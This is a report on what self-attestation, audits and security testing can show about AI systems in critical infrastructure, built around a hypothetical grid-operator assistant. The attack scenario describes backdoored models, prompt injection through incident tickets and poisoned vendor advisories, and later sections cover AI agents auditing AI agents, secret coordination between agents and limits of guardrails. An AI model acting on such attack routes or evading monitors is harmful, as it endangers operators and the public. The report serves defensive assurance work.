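# What self-attestation and independent security testing can show about AI systems in critical infrastructure

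## The claims, the systems and the kinds of evidence

Critical infrastructure means systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services, such as electricity, water, transport, health care and finance. The companies and public bodies that run them have long used statistical models. They now also use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data; large language models, which produce text in response to requests; and AI agents, which can take actions as well as give answers.

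Outsiders seldom get to examine the AI systems used in critical infrastructure. Most of what regulators, customers and researchers know about the security of these systems comes from questionnaire answers, signed statements, audit files and certificates supplied by the operators. Other evidence comes from people who attack a system with permission and report how far they got. How well this evidence supports a claim that a system is secure depends on exactly what is claimed, who gathered the evidence and how.

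### How operators use AI

Power grids and waterworks run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels. The bottom levels contain sensors and the local controllers that regulate a single process. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that flag anomalies. Higher up, models search control-system data for early signs of equipment trouble or predict when a machine will need maintenance. Language models and agents are mostly at the top, in the business network, where they sometimes work on data that the operator has exported from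 the plant. A language-model assistant therefore usually affects physical equipment through a person who acts on its advice.

Electric utilities use AI to help forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first, according to Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities also use it for facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service.

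Vendors now also offer AI assistants for operations staff. Survalent's *Themis Intelligence Introduces Utility Knowledge Base (UKB) and Human-Guided Intelligence (HGI) Framework* (2026) is a press release for a product that gathers control-room procedures, emergency plans and engineering standards into one store, on which an AI system bases its recommendations. The company stresses that people remain responsible for every operational action. Air Space Intelligence (2026) announced that it would supply the utility National Grid with decision support for planning and outage mapping. Both sources are vendor announcements, so they are better evidence of what vendors offer than of what control rooms rely on.

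Agents that use tools seem to be at an earlier stage, at least on the grid. One of the 278 research projects the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 is a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" from the Electric Power Research Institute, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

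Even the extent of AI use is hard to establish from outside. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel petitioned the utility regulator for a review. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reported that they cited statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. Tong's office knows that utilities use AI, but the scope of that use is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). A month earlier, New York's Public Service Commission had ordered its utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. Without such an inventory, it is unclear which systems a claim that "our AI is secure" covers.

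### An electricity operator's assistant

This report uses a hypothetical case throughout. It comes from *SoK*, a review of research on AI risk in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A transmission operator deploys a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support operational decisions. The assistant consults engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures. An adversary corrupts one of those sources, or a model update, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. An engineer who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. The action may change protection settings and strain neighbouring systems, and other tools may then reuse the same false information.

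An attacker could start from any of these places:

- The model. Someone who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger occurs. Thapa and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may pass ordinary validation if the trigger is absent from the test data.
- The retrieved documents. Anyone who can edit an incident ticket can put false facts in front of the model. They can also write instructions into the ticket that the model follows as if the operator had given them, an attack known as prompt injection.
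- The tool permissions. In the scenario the assistant only recommends. If the operator also lets it open work orders or change settings, an attacker who steers the assistant gains those powers as well.
- The supplier. A corrupted update can reach every operator that uses the same model. Some OT devices now arrive with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, as CISA and its partners note.
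- The surrounding network. The assistant needs data from the plant, and each connection is a possible route back in. The agencies therefore prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the assistant never holds a standing connection into the OT network.

The engineer belongs on the list too, because the attack in the scenario works only if a person accepts the advice. So does a colleague who pastes grid notes into a public chatbot without telling anyone. Thapa and colleagues use the common name for this, shadow AI. It is difficult to assess by any method because nobody has recorded it.

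### Four claims that people confuse

Suppose the operator worries about tampered documents and decides to restrict what the assistant may retrieve. Its managers could then make any of four claims:

1. A policy exists. The operator has a written rule that the assistant may use documents from approved sources only.
2. A control is installed. The software checks each document's digital signature, a code that shows who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since, and rejects files without a valid one.
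3. The control withstands attack. Skilled people who try to get a false document past the check fail.
4. The whole system is secure. No attacker of a stated strength can use the assistant to cause serious harm, whether through the documents, the model, the tools, the supplier, the network or the staff.

The CSIRO scenario shows how an installed control can fail to withstand an attack. The adversary corrupts a source upstream of the operator. If that source is the vendor's own advisory channel, the false advisory may well carry a valid signature, and a signature check working as designed would then accept it. Thapa and colleagues make the general point that signing and provenance records (records of where a component came from) establish origin and integrity but "do not by themselves prove safe behavior" under operating conditions.

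Even an unbeatable signature check would not show that the whole system is secure, because an attacker could target the model update instead. Conversely, a system with a weak check may still be secure if an engineer compares every switching recommendation with the actual state of the grid before acting. Verdicts on individual controls therefore can't simply be added up to judge the security of the whole system. Thapa and colleagues call for "compositional robustness", meaning safety when several attacks and operational stresses combine, whereas much existing research tests one manipulation at a time.

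Installed controls can also differ from policy. An administrator may switch on signature checks that no policy requires, and a policy may go unimplemented for years. Even if the operator requires an engineer to approve each switching action and the software has an approval button, a regulator cannot tell from these facts whether the engineer would catch a plausible error during a storm.

When New York ordered its reports, a National Grid spokesperson told WXXI News that the company maintains policies, processes and controls to safeguard customer data and comply with the law. This is easy to mistake for a stronger claim. He said that policies and controls exist but did not say that anyone had attacked those controls, and he was talking about customer data rather than the operation of the grid.

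### The kinds of evidence

Self-report is any account an operator or developer gives of its own security, including answers to interviews and questionnaires. The New York filings will be self-report. Self-attestation is a more formal statement, usually signed, that an organisation meets specified security requirements. For example, the assistant's vendor might attest that it scans every model update before release. The signature gives the regulator a person to hold responsible, but it adds no new observation of the software.

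In a document audit, someone checks policies, records and configurations against a standard without attacking the system. An auditor of the assistant could read the retrieval policy, look up the settings of the signature check and, if the utility keeps logs, sample them to see which documents the assistant used. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, but if it is right, an auditor at many utilities could review little besides policies.

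Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Depending on the standard, the certifier may have read documents, run laboratory tests or done both. CISA and its partners caution that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office IT, so a certificate for the assistant might not cover its use in a control room.

The remaining kinds of evidence involve an attack. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope and time. Testers might get two weeks and an ordinary employee's account, and try to plant a document in the assistant's store. A red-team exercise imitates a real adversary and also tests whether the defenders notice and respond, so the control-room staff would normally not know when to expect it. An adversarial evaluation tests an AI system with inputs or situations designed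 to make it fail or violate its security rules. Evaluators could feed the assistant several hundred doctored advisories and count how often it recommends something unsafe. The count depends heavily on how much effort went into the advisories. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it, is much harder to withstand than a fixed list of known attacks.

Every assessment also has a scope, which is the set of systems, components, time period and kinds of attack it covers. A penetration test of the office network and an adversarial evaluation of the model on its own can both find no problems when neither has examined the document store between the network and the model. If the vendor later replaces the model, the evaluation describes a model the operator no longer runs.

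### Who produces the evidence, and does anyone attack anything?

People often contrast "attestation" with "testing", as though the choice were between an operator's word and an outsider's attack. This contrast mixes two questions. One is about independence, the degree to which those who produce or judge the evidence are free of the interests and control of the party being judged. The other is whether the evidence is live, meaning that someone actually carries out an attack, either on the working system or on a copy of it. The answers vary separately:

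| | The operator or supplier produces it | An outsider produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks anything | Self-report; self-attestation; internal document audit | Outside document audit; certification that rests on documents |
| Somebody attacks something | The operator's own penetration test or red-team exercise; the supplier's own adversarial evaluation | Penetration test, red-team exercise or adversarial evaluation by an outside team; certification that requires such attacks |

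An operator's own penetration test examines the live system but isn't independent. The operator's staff may know the system better than any outsider could, but they also decide what to attack and which results to publish. An independent auditor who reviews documents has less reason to flatter the operator, but sees only what the records contain and doesn't test the live system. Which kind of evidence is worth more probably depends on the claim.

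Official usage does not separate the question of who tests a system from the question of whether the test involves attacking it. *AI Red Teaming*, by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, defines AI red teaming as the "third-party safety and security evaluation" of AI systems. Read literally, this excludes attacks by a vendor's staff on their own assistant, and it could include an outside review that involves no attacks. By contrast, the 2025 joint guidance from CISA and its partners lists AI red teaming among the things operators and engineers should do when they monitor a maintenance system, and does not mention a third party. The same agencies tell operators to conduct regular security audits of AI systems or to obtain proof that the vendor conducts them, but proof of a vendor's own audit is still the vendor's evidence, even when the operator holds it.

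"Testing" also covers many tests that have no attacker. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services to evaluate AI tools for grid operators in the laboratory's own grid operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Running a hurricane scenario through such a tool can show whether it helps the operator, but showing how well it withstands an attack requires someone to play the attacker.

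*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats auditing and red-teaming as separate work. It draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field should do next. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are opinions about where to spend effort and do not measure how well either method works. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and auditing and could gain from the recommendations. RAND, the research organisation where several of the other authors work, therefore had reviewers without a financial interest check the paper. Outside testers may have commercial interests of their own, even though the operator does not control them.

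The next table matches each kind of evidence with the four claims. Its entries follow from the definitions alone, and what auditors, certifiers and testers have found may not support them.

| Evidence | A policy exists | A control is installed | The control withstands attack | The whole system is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Yes, on the operator's word | Yes, on the operator's word | No | No |
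| Self-attestation | Yes, with a named signatory | Yes, with a named signatory | No | No |
| Document audit | Yes, directly | Partly, from settings and logs | No | No |
| Certification | Yes, if the standard requires one | Yes, within the certificate's scope | Only if the standard requires attacks | No |
| Penetration test | No | For controls the testers run into | For the attacks they tried | Can refute it; cannot establish it |
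| Red-team exercise | Partly: shows whether staff follow it | For controls the attackers run into | Yes, including detection and response, for the routes they tried | Comes closest, within its scope |
| Adversarial evaluation | No | For safeguards on the AI system | For the inputs tried; more convincing with an adaptive attacker | No, unless staff and network are in scope |

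## What each kind of evidence can prove in principle

Secure and insecure operators can both sign an attestation or pass a test, so such evidence is useful to the extent that insecure operators find it harder to produce. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim. The new odds that the claim is true equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

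### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. A regulator oversees 1,000 operators, of which 300 run AI systems that are secure as a whole, but it does not know which 300. It invites every operator to sign an attestation of security, and 98% of the secure operators and 70% of the insecure ones sign. It also sends testers to every operator, and 95% of the secure systems and 25% of the insecure ones pass.

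| What the regulator sees | Secure operators (of 300) | Insecure operators (of 700) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the operator is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the attestation | 294 | 490 | 1.4 | 37.5% |
| Declines to sign | 6 | 210 | 1/15 | 2.8% |
| Passes the test | 285 | 175 | 3.8 | 62% |
| Fails the test | 15 | 525 | 1/15 | 2.8% |

Before any evidence, the probability that an operator is secure is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. An attestation multiplies the starting odds by 0.98/0.70 = 1.4, which raises the probability to only 37.5%. A passed test multiplies the starting odds by 0.95/0.25 = 3.8, which raises the probability to about 62%, so more than a third of the operators that pass are still insecure.

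The test is stronger evidence here because it stops most insecure operators, whereas most of them sign the attestation. If hurried testers or a narrow scope let 70% of insecure systems pass, a pass would be slightly weaker evidence than a signature (a ratio of 1.36). Besides knowing that a system was tested, a reader therefore needs some idea of how often tests of that kind miss real weaknesses.

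The starting probability also matters. If 80% of operators were secure, a signature would raise the probability that a given operator is secure to about 85%, and a passed test would raise it to about 94%. Reporting only the final percentage hides how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from what was already believed.

The strength of an attestation as evidence also depends on the claim. Few operators would attest to a written policy they don't have if the regulator can ask to see it, so a signature may be good evidence that the policy exists. It is much weaker evidence that the policy keeps out a determined attacker, because operators with weak controls may be just as willing to sign.

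We can multiply the ratios for signing and passing only if the two are unrelated once we know whether the operator is secure. For an operator that does both, multiplying gives 5.3 and a probability of about 70%. But signing and passing may well be related, because an operator that has fixed only what assessors usually look at will probably do both.

### Why admissions are stronger evidence than assurances

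Suppose the regulator reads a refusal to sign as an admission of weakness. In the example, an admission shifts the odds by a factor of 15, while an assurance shifts them by a factor of 1.4. Every operator gains from claiming to be secure, whether or not it is. A secure operator has little reason to admit weakness, because an admission invites inspections and awkward questions from customers.

A failed test has the same ratio as a refusal, 1/15. Testing has the advantage in this example because it exposes 525 of the 700 insecure operators, while refusals expose only 210.

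An admission can serve the speaker's interest, as when a security manager who wants a bigger budget exaggerates a problem. Operators also can't admit to problems they haven't looked for. A utility that reports unsigned documents in its AI assistant's store may therefore be safer than a neighbour that reports nothing, because it has at least checked.

Penalties for false statements can raise the ratio, mainly by deterring operators who know they are insecure from signing. Suppose 70% of insecure operators sign, 40% knowing that they are insecure and 30% believing that they are secure. A heavy penalty deters everyone in the first group, but it also deters some secure operators, so 90% of them sign instead of 98%. The ratio rises from 1.4 to 0.90/0.30 = 3, and a signature now raises the probability of security to about 56%, nearly as far as the test does. Harsher penalties would not help much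 after that, because the remaining false statements come from people who believe them. Refusals also become weaker evidence, because more of the secure operators now decline to sign. Their ratio goes from 1/15 to 1/7.

Penalties can also backfire. If the law punishes only people who knowingly make false statements, operators have a reason not to look for problems, and their lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording that no tester could refute. Finding out how often attestations are false requires studies that compare operators' statements with outside checks.

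### What a clean test result proves

Suppose that testers make 300 random attempts to plant a document that leads the grid operator's assistant to recommend something unsafe, and none succeeds. Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that this chance stays the same and that the attempts are independent. Then the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

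$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1% per attempt.

The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. The 95% means that if the rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such test runs would find no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%.

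Most attackers try more than once, so a small chance of success per attempt adds up. An attacker with 500 independent tries at 1% each succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, which is over 99%. Keeping that attacker's overall chance below 5% would require a per-attempt chance of about 0.01%, and testers would need roughly 29,000 attempts without a success to show that it was that low.

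Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. A system that no attempt can breach always survives 300 attempts. A system with $p$ = 1% survives them about 5% of the time, so a clean record favours the unbreachable system by about 20 to 1. But a system with $p$ = 0.1% survives 74% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.35, about as weak as the attestation in the invented example. The attacker with 500 tries would nevertheless get into such a system 39% of the time.

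All of this assumes that testers draw their attempts at random from a well-defined population. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), a critique of the draft EU AI Act, explains what that requires. Assessors must describe the application precisely enough to draw random cases from it, set minimum performance levels according to the risks, and test on cases that developers have no information about. The paper rejects fixed test sets for certification because information about them would eventually leak. One author works for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company that could gain from mandatory testing, but the statistical point is standard.

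Nessler and colleagues mainly address ordinary use and treat guards against malicious attack separately. Their method would suit a transmission operator that wanted to know how often its assistant misreads incident tickets. The operator could test the assistant on a random sample of past tickets, provided the vendor had not trained on them.

### Attackers do not choose at random

Suppose there are a million ways to word a false vendor advisory, and 50 of them fool the assistant. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random will find none of the 50 about 98.5% of the time, and can correctly report that fewer than 1% of random wordings succeed. When the assistant ignores a draft, an adaptive attacker revises it and tries again until one works. The attacker can then reuse that draft, perhaps against another utility that bought the same product, and its chance of succeeding again may be close to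 100%.

The rule of three puts no limit on what an attacker who adapts can achieve, however many random attempts the testers make, because the attacker's attempts are not independent and don't come from the population the testers sampled. A test team that adapts in the same way gives better evidence, but a clean result shows only that this team failed to break the system with the access, knowledge and time it had. Evaluations that use adaptive attackers against AI systems can measure how much adapting improves the attacks.

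### When reviewers share a blind spot

An operator could respond by adding more reviewers, which helps only if they miss different things. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, built a model of this problem for audits of AI agents, including audits in which a second AI agent does the checking. They grade independence from 0 to 3 on three axes:

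| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | Which components do auditor and audited system share? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's operators, or the agent itself | The same model, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote the account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
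| 2 | A separate firm that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | A provider who falsifies records before signing them; an outside witness would expose later changes |
| 3 | A third party such as a regulator, with enforceable access | No learned component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who compromises the protected hardware that produced the records |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on three axes. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an average would give the audit too much credit, because someone can get an undeserved good report by defeating only one axis. A regulator's own auditor gets grade 0 if it runs the audited agent's model and relies on the agent's account of events. If a supplier won't disclose its components, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. The grades concern who could have tampered with a record, but a genuine record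 may still cover only part of what happened, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each record to state its scope.

To see what shared components do, let $p_A$ be the probability that the audited system misses a fault, $p_B$ the probability that the reviewer misses it, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. Then

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If the misses are independent, the correlation $\rho$ is zero and only $p_A p_B$ remains. The other term is the covariance of the misses, which equals $\rho$ times their two standard deviations. If each party misses 10% of faults, 1% get past both when $\rho$ = 0, rising to 10% when $\rho$ = 1, where the reviewer catches none of the faults the system missed. When $\rho$ = 0.4375, the share is 0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09, or about 4.9%, so the reviewer catches only about half of the faults the system missed, compared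 with 90% if the misses were independent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander derive 0.4375 from a study by Kohli in which nine language models from seven families acted as judges. Together, the models' verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. The models rated generated text and did not audit anything, so Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the result as only indicative for audits. Using people or separately written software doesn't guarantee independence either. The paper cites Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than chance would predict, presumably because some inputs are hard for everyone.

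The paper's most quotable number is 5.9%. It is the share of missed faults that an internal audit of a hypothetical purchasing agent would find and report, if the audit team used a second agent from the same model family and relied on the provider's logs. It rests on three assumptions that the authors declare and did not measure:

- Each party misses 10% of faults.
- The second agent shares the cause of 90% of its misses with the audited agent.
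- The internal team reports 60% of the faults that the second agent catches.

Together, the 10% and the 90% imply that the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the purchasing agent missed, and multiplying that by 0.6 gives 5.9%. This applies to two of the four kinds of fault in the model (a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, and a duplicate invoice with altered payee details). The model gives zero for the other two (an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agents) because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that only tamper-evident records can reveal them. When they vary the 90% between 80% and 95% and the 60% between 40% and 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also omits false alarms and anything that human auditors discover for themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting the numbers as expected detection rates for a real system.

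The model is more useful for comparing ways to organise an audit. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's model family and tamper-evident records reports 8.9% of missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with different components and well-protected records reports 51.6%, although this falls to 30.6% under a more cautious assumption about what its deterministic checks can catch. The internal team's overall grade is only 1, yet its 51.6% is better than the 45.8% for an audit with grade 2 on every axis. The paper therefore recommends that auditors publish all three grades along with the lowest.

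The grid operator might use a second model from the same vendor to check switching recommendations, but the doctored ticket that misled the assistant could well mislead the checker too. A simple program that compares each recommendation with the measured state of the grid doesn't use the assistant's model, but it could still receive false data if it reads through the same connection as the assistant.

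### What mathematical proofs rule out

A single working exploit proves that a system is insecure, and anyone can run it again to check. No list of failed attempts can prove that no exploit exists, because that claim covers every possible input. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes this argument about the exploits that OpenAI's agents wrote during an evaluation in July 2026, and concludes that only a proof could assure security.

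*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows how hard such proofs can be. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is true. Watching it run might reveal a violation but could never show that it is safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules backed by machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. This worst-case result does not give a probability of harm, and his simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases are adversarial rather than typical.

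In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that, for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will make an AI system disregard its rules. *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published the proof in May. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) assumes a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. One version of the theorem allows prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. Another covers real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text.

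The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the unlimited version runs as follows:

1. Pick a number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since an attacker can always lengthen one with harmless text, but only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
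2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. This program contains the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and a fixed amount of other code. For large $n$ it is much shorter than $n$ bits.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, it would be a short program for something that supposedly has none. So it never outputs anything, and the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

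This establishes that some truths about forbidden prompts are beyond any such checker, but those truths concern the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would stop it. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but his 2025 text does not show how this follows from the theorem. The policy "Block every prompt that contains the word *breaker*" shows why that step is needed. It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet a one-line filter enforces it perfectly.

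The version for real systems has the same gap. When prompts have a maximum length, a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle enforce any policy exactly. Vassilev points out that nobody could compile or test such a list, but that obstacle is practical and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, offer firmer support for a more modest conclusion, that no filter can enforce certain policies perfectly. They assume that a language model can produce any finite text. Under that assumption, a filter that never errs in either direction is possible for decidable policies and for no others. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable. In their idealised examples, policies that depend on whether a text is true, or on what a program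 does when it runs, are undecidable, and every filter for such a policy misjudges infinitely many outputs. These errors could still be very rare in ordinary use, so the theorem does not show that guardrails are ineffective. They recommend that rules about meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate for a specified use and adversary.

NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the missing step either. NIST recommends constant red-teaming to find new adversarial prompts, continual updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible because attackers keep learning. Vassilev's proof doesn't show how to find a successful prompt or estimate how long the search would take, so a regulator cannot use it to determine how secure any particular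 assistant is.

Some rules allow an exact guarantee. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor which sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions. An operator could therefore prove in principle that "no command from the assistant's account reaches a circuit breaker", because software outside the model can intercept every such command, as long as no route bypasses it. That proof would not cover an engineer who follows the assistant's bad advice and operates the breaker by hand. The result does not extend to the rule "the assistant never recommends an unsafe switching action", because whether a recommendation breaks that rule depends on its meaning and on the state of the grid.

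## Self-assessments compared with outside checks

Real regulators have to use outside checks to estimate figures like the 70% of insecure operators who would sign an attestation in the invented example. The checks below cover government agencies, a defence contractor, water utilities and listed companies. None examined controls on an AI system. They mostly concern ordinary security measures such as passwords, software updates and written plans, but these protect AI systems too. For example, a former employee whose account still works could edit the incident tickets that a grid operator's AI assistant reads.

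### Australian government agencies

Since 2013, Australian government agencies have had to assess themselves every year against security requirements. These include four basic measures known as the Top Four: letting only approved programs run, installing security updates for applications, installing them for operating systems, and restricting administrator accounts. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has checked some of the results. In 2018 it reported on three agencies it had picked for the character and sensitivity of the information they held.

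Two of the three agencies had reported their compliance accurately. The Treasury complied with all four measures, and Geoscience Australia complied with none. The National Archives complied with two but had wrongly reported that it also complied with the other two.

Geoscience Australia accurately reported that its security was poor, and the ANAO judged it vulnerable to both external attacks and internal breaches. Even if every agency reported accurately, many could still be insecure.

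The National Archives may have made its errors in good faith. ANAO noted that the agencies had no comprehensive guidance, test plans or grading schemes. It also warned that an official model for rating security maturity didn't match the definitions in the government's security manual, so agencies that used the model could unintentionally overstate their compliance.

In a follow-up audit in 2020–21, ANAO examined how seven agencies had implemented the Top Four. None had fully implemented all four. Three had claimed full implementation of at least one measure in their 2018–19 self-assessments, and two of them were each wrong about one measure. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had not fully restricted administrator privileges. The Attorney-General's Department, which runs the self-assessment scheme, had not fully implemented operating-system updates. The Future Fund, which manages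 government investments, was right about both of the measures it claimed.

ANAO judged accuracy only for these three. For agencies that had admitted shortfalls, it reviewed their improvement plans instead, so the audit can't show whether agencies sometimes rate themselves too low.

Some of the shortcomings ANAO found were in documentation. It advised the Prime Minister's department to document that the people who approve administrator accounts had confirmed the need for them, and the Attorney-General's Department to carry out and document risk assessments for the updates it had not installed. In both cases ANAO concluded that the measure itself was incomplete. But an agency can also restrict accounts sensibly and keep poor records, so a rating may be correct even if an auditor finds no evidence for it. To check, someone would have to inspect the accounts or try to misuse one.

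Across the two audits, three of the six agencies whose accuracy ANAO judged had made an error. The six weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 12% to 88%.

ANAO also published two government-wide figures that are close but not directly comparable. In 2018–19, 72% of agencies reported that they had not fully implemented the cyber security policy, so at most 28% claimed that they had. In ANAO's own audits since 2014, 24% of agencies complied with the Top Four. These figures cover different requirements, years and agencies. Even if they covered the same ones, one agency's overstatement could cancel another's understatement, so similar totals would not show that individual ratings were right.

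Nobody in government was checking the ratings routinely. In 2018 ANAO recommended a programme to verify them, and the Attorney-General's Department agreed to that part only in principle. At the follow-up there was still no process for verifying them. ANAO made a similar recommendation, and the department again agreed in principle.

### A defence contractor's score

The US Department of Defense requires contractors that handle sensitive defence information to implement a NIST standard with 110 requirements. Since the end of November 2020, it has also required them to post a score showing how far they have done so. A contractor that meets every requirement scores 110, and each unmet requirement lowers the score. Failing an important requirement takes off several points, and the average deduction is nearly three, so the lowest possible score is −203.

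MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, posted a score of 104 in January 2021, which allows at most six unmet requirements. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company did not correct the posted score until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It later agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025). MORSECORP admitted the scores and the dates. The government alleged that the company had knowingly made false claims for payment, but the parties settled before any court ruled on that allegation.

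The scores are 246 points apart on a scale that spans 313. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the company reports that the consultant found about 22% of the controls implemented, or roughly 24 of the 110. The other 78% were missing or only partly implemented, so some of the gap may come from a stricter view of what counts as implemented. The consultant also proposed 72 plans to fix the problems. Of these, 28 concerned only documentation and 44 involved technical work, so poor record-keeping can't account for most of the shortfall.

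Some controls could have lapsed in the eighteen months between the two scores, but MORSECORP admitted that from January 2018 to February 2023 it had never fully implemented all the controls, including some whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of its network. It also admitted that until 21 January 2021, the day it posted the 104, it had no consolidated written plan describing how each of its systems met the requirements.

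For more than ten months, MORSECORP had the consultant's score while the Department of Defense had only the company's self-reported score of 104, so the outside assessment was of no use to the department during that time. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model allows for internal teams that withhold findings. MORSECORP had hired an outside firm, but the company still decided what to pass on. The case came to light through a whistleblower, Kevin Berich, who sued in January 2023 and was due to receive $851,000 of the settlement.

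Outside assessors later gave the company 57 in June 2023, 82 that October and a perfect 110 in May 2024. A contractor's score can evidently rise from very low to perfect in under two years, so an old score may be a poor guide to current security even if it was accurate at the time.

Even an accurate score of 110 would also leave most questions about an AI assistant unanswered, because the NIST standard is designed to protect confidential government information on contractors' networks. A utility could meet all 110 requirements and still run an assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action after reading a vendor advisory that someone has tampered with.

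### Water systems that certified their own plans

US law requires every community water system that serves more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, including cyber risks, and to write an emergency response plan. The utility must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done both, then review the documents and certify again every five years. About 9,930 systems must do this in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to WaterISAC's *EPA Accepting Certifications for AWIA Section 2013 2025-2026 Submission Cycle* (2024). The utility certifies only that the documents exist, which resembles the first of the four claims set out earlier.

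EPA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, reviewed the first cycle in *The EPA Met 2018 Water Security Requirements but Needs to Improve Oversight* (2022). It found that about 19% of water systems, serving 40 million people, missed the deadline for certifying their risk assessments. EPA had not reviewed the quality of the completed assessments, so certification did not distinguish thorough assessments from careless ones.

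Some certificates also became outdated almost immediately. In February 2021, EPA raised its estimates of the likelihood of cyberattacks on water systems. The deadlines for medium and large systems had already passed, and EPA OIG noted that those utilities did not have to revise their assessments.

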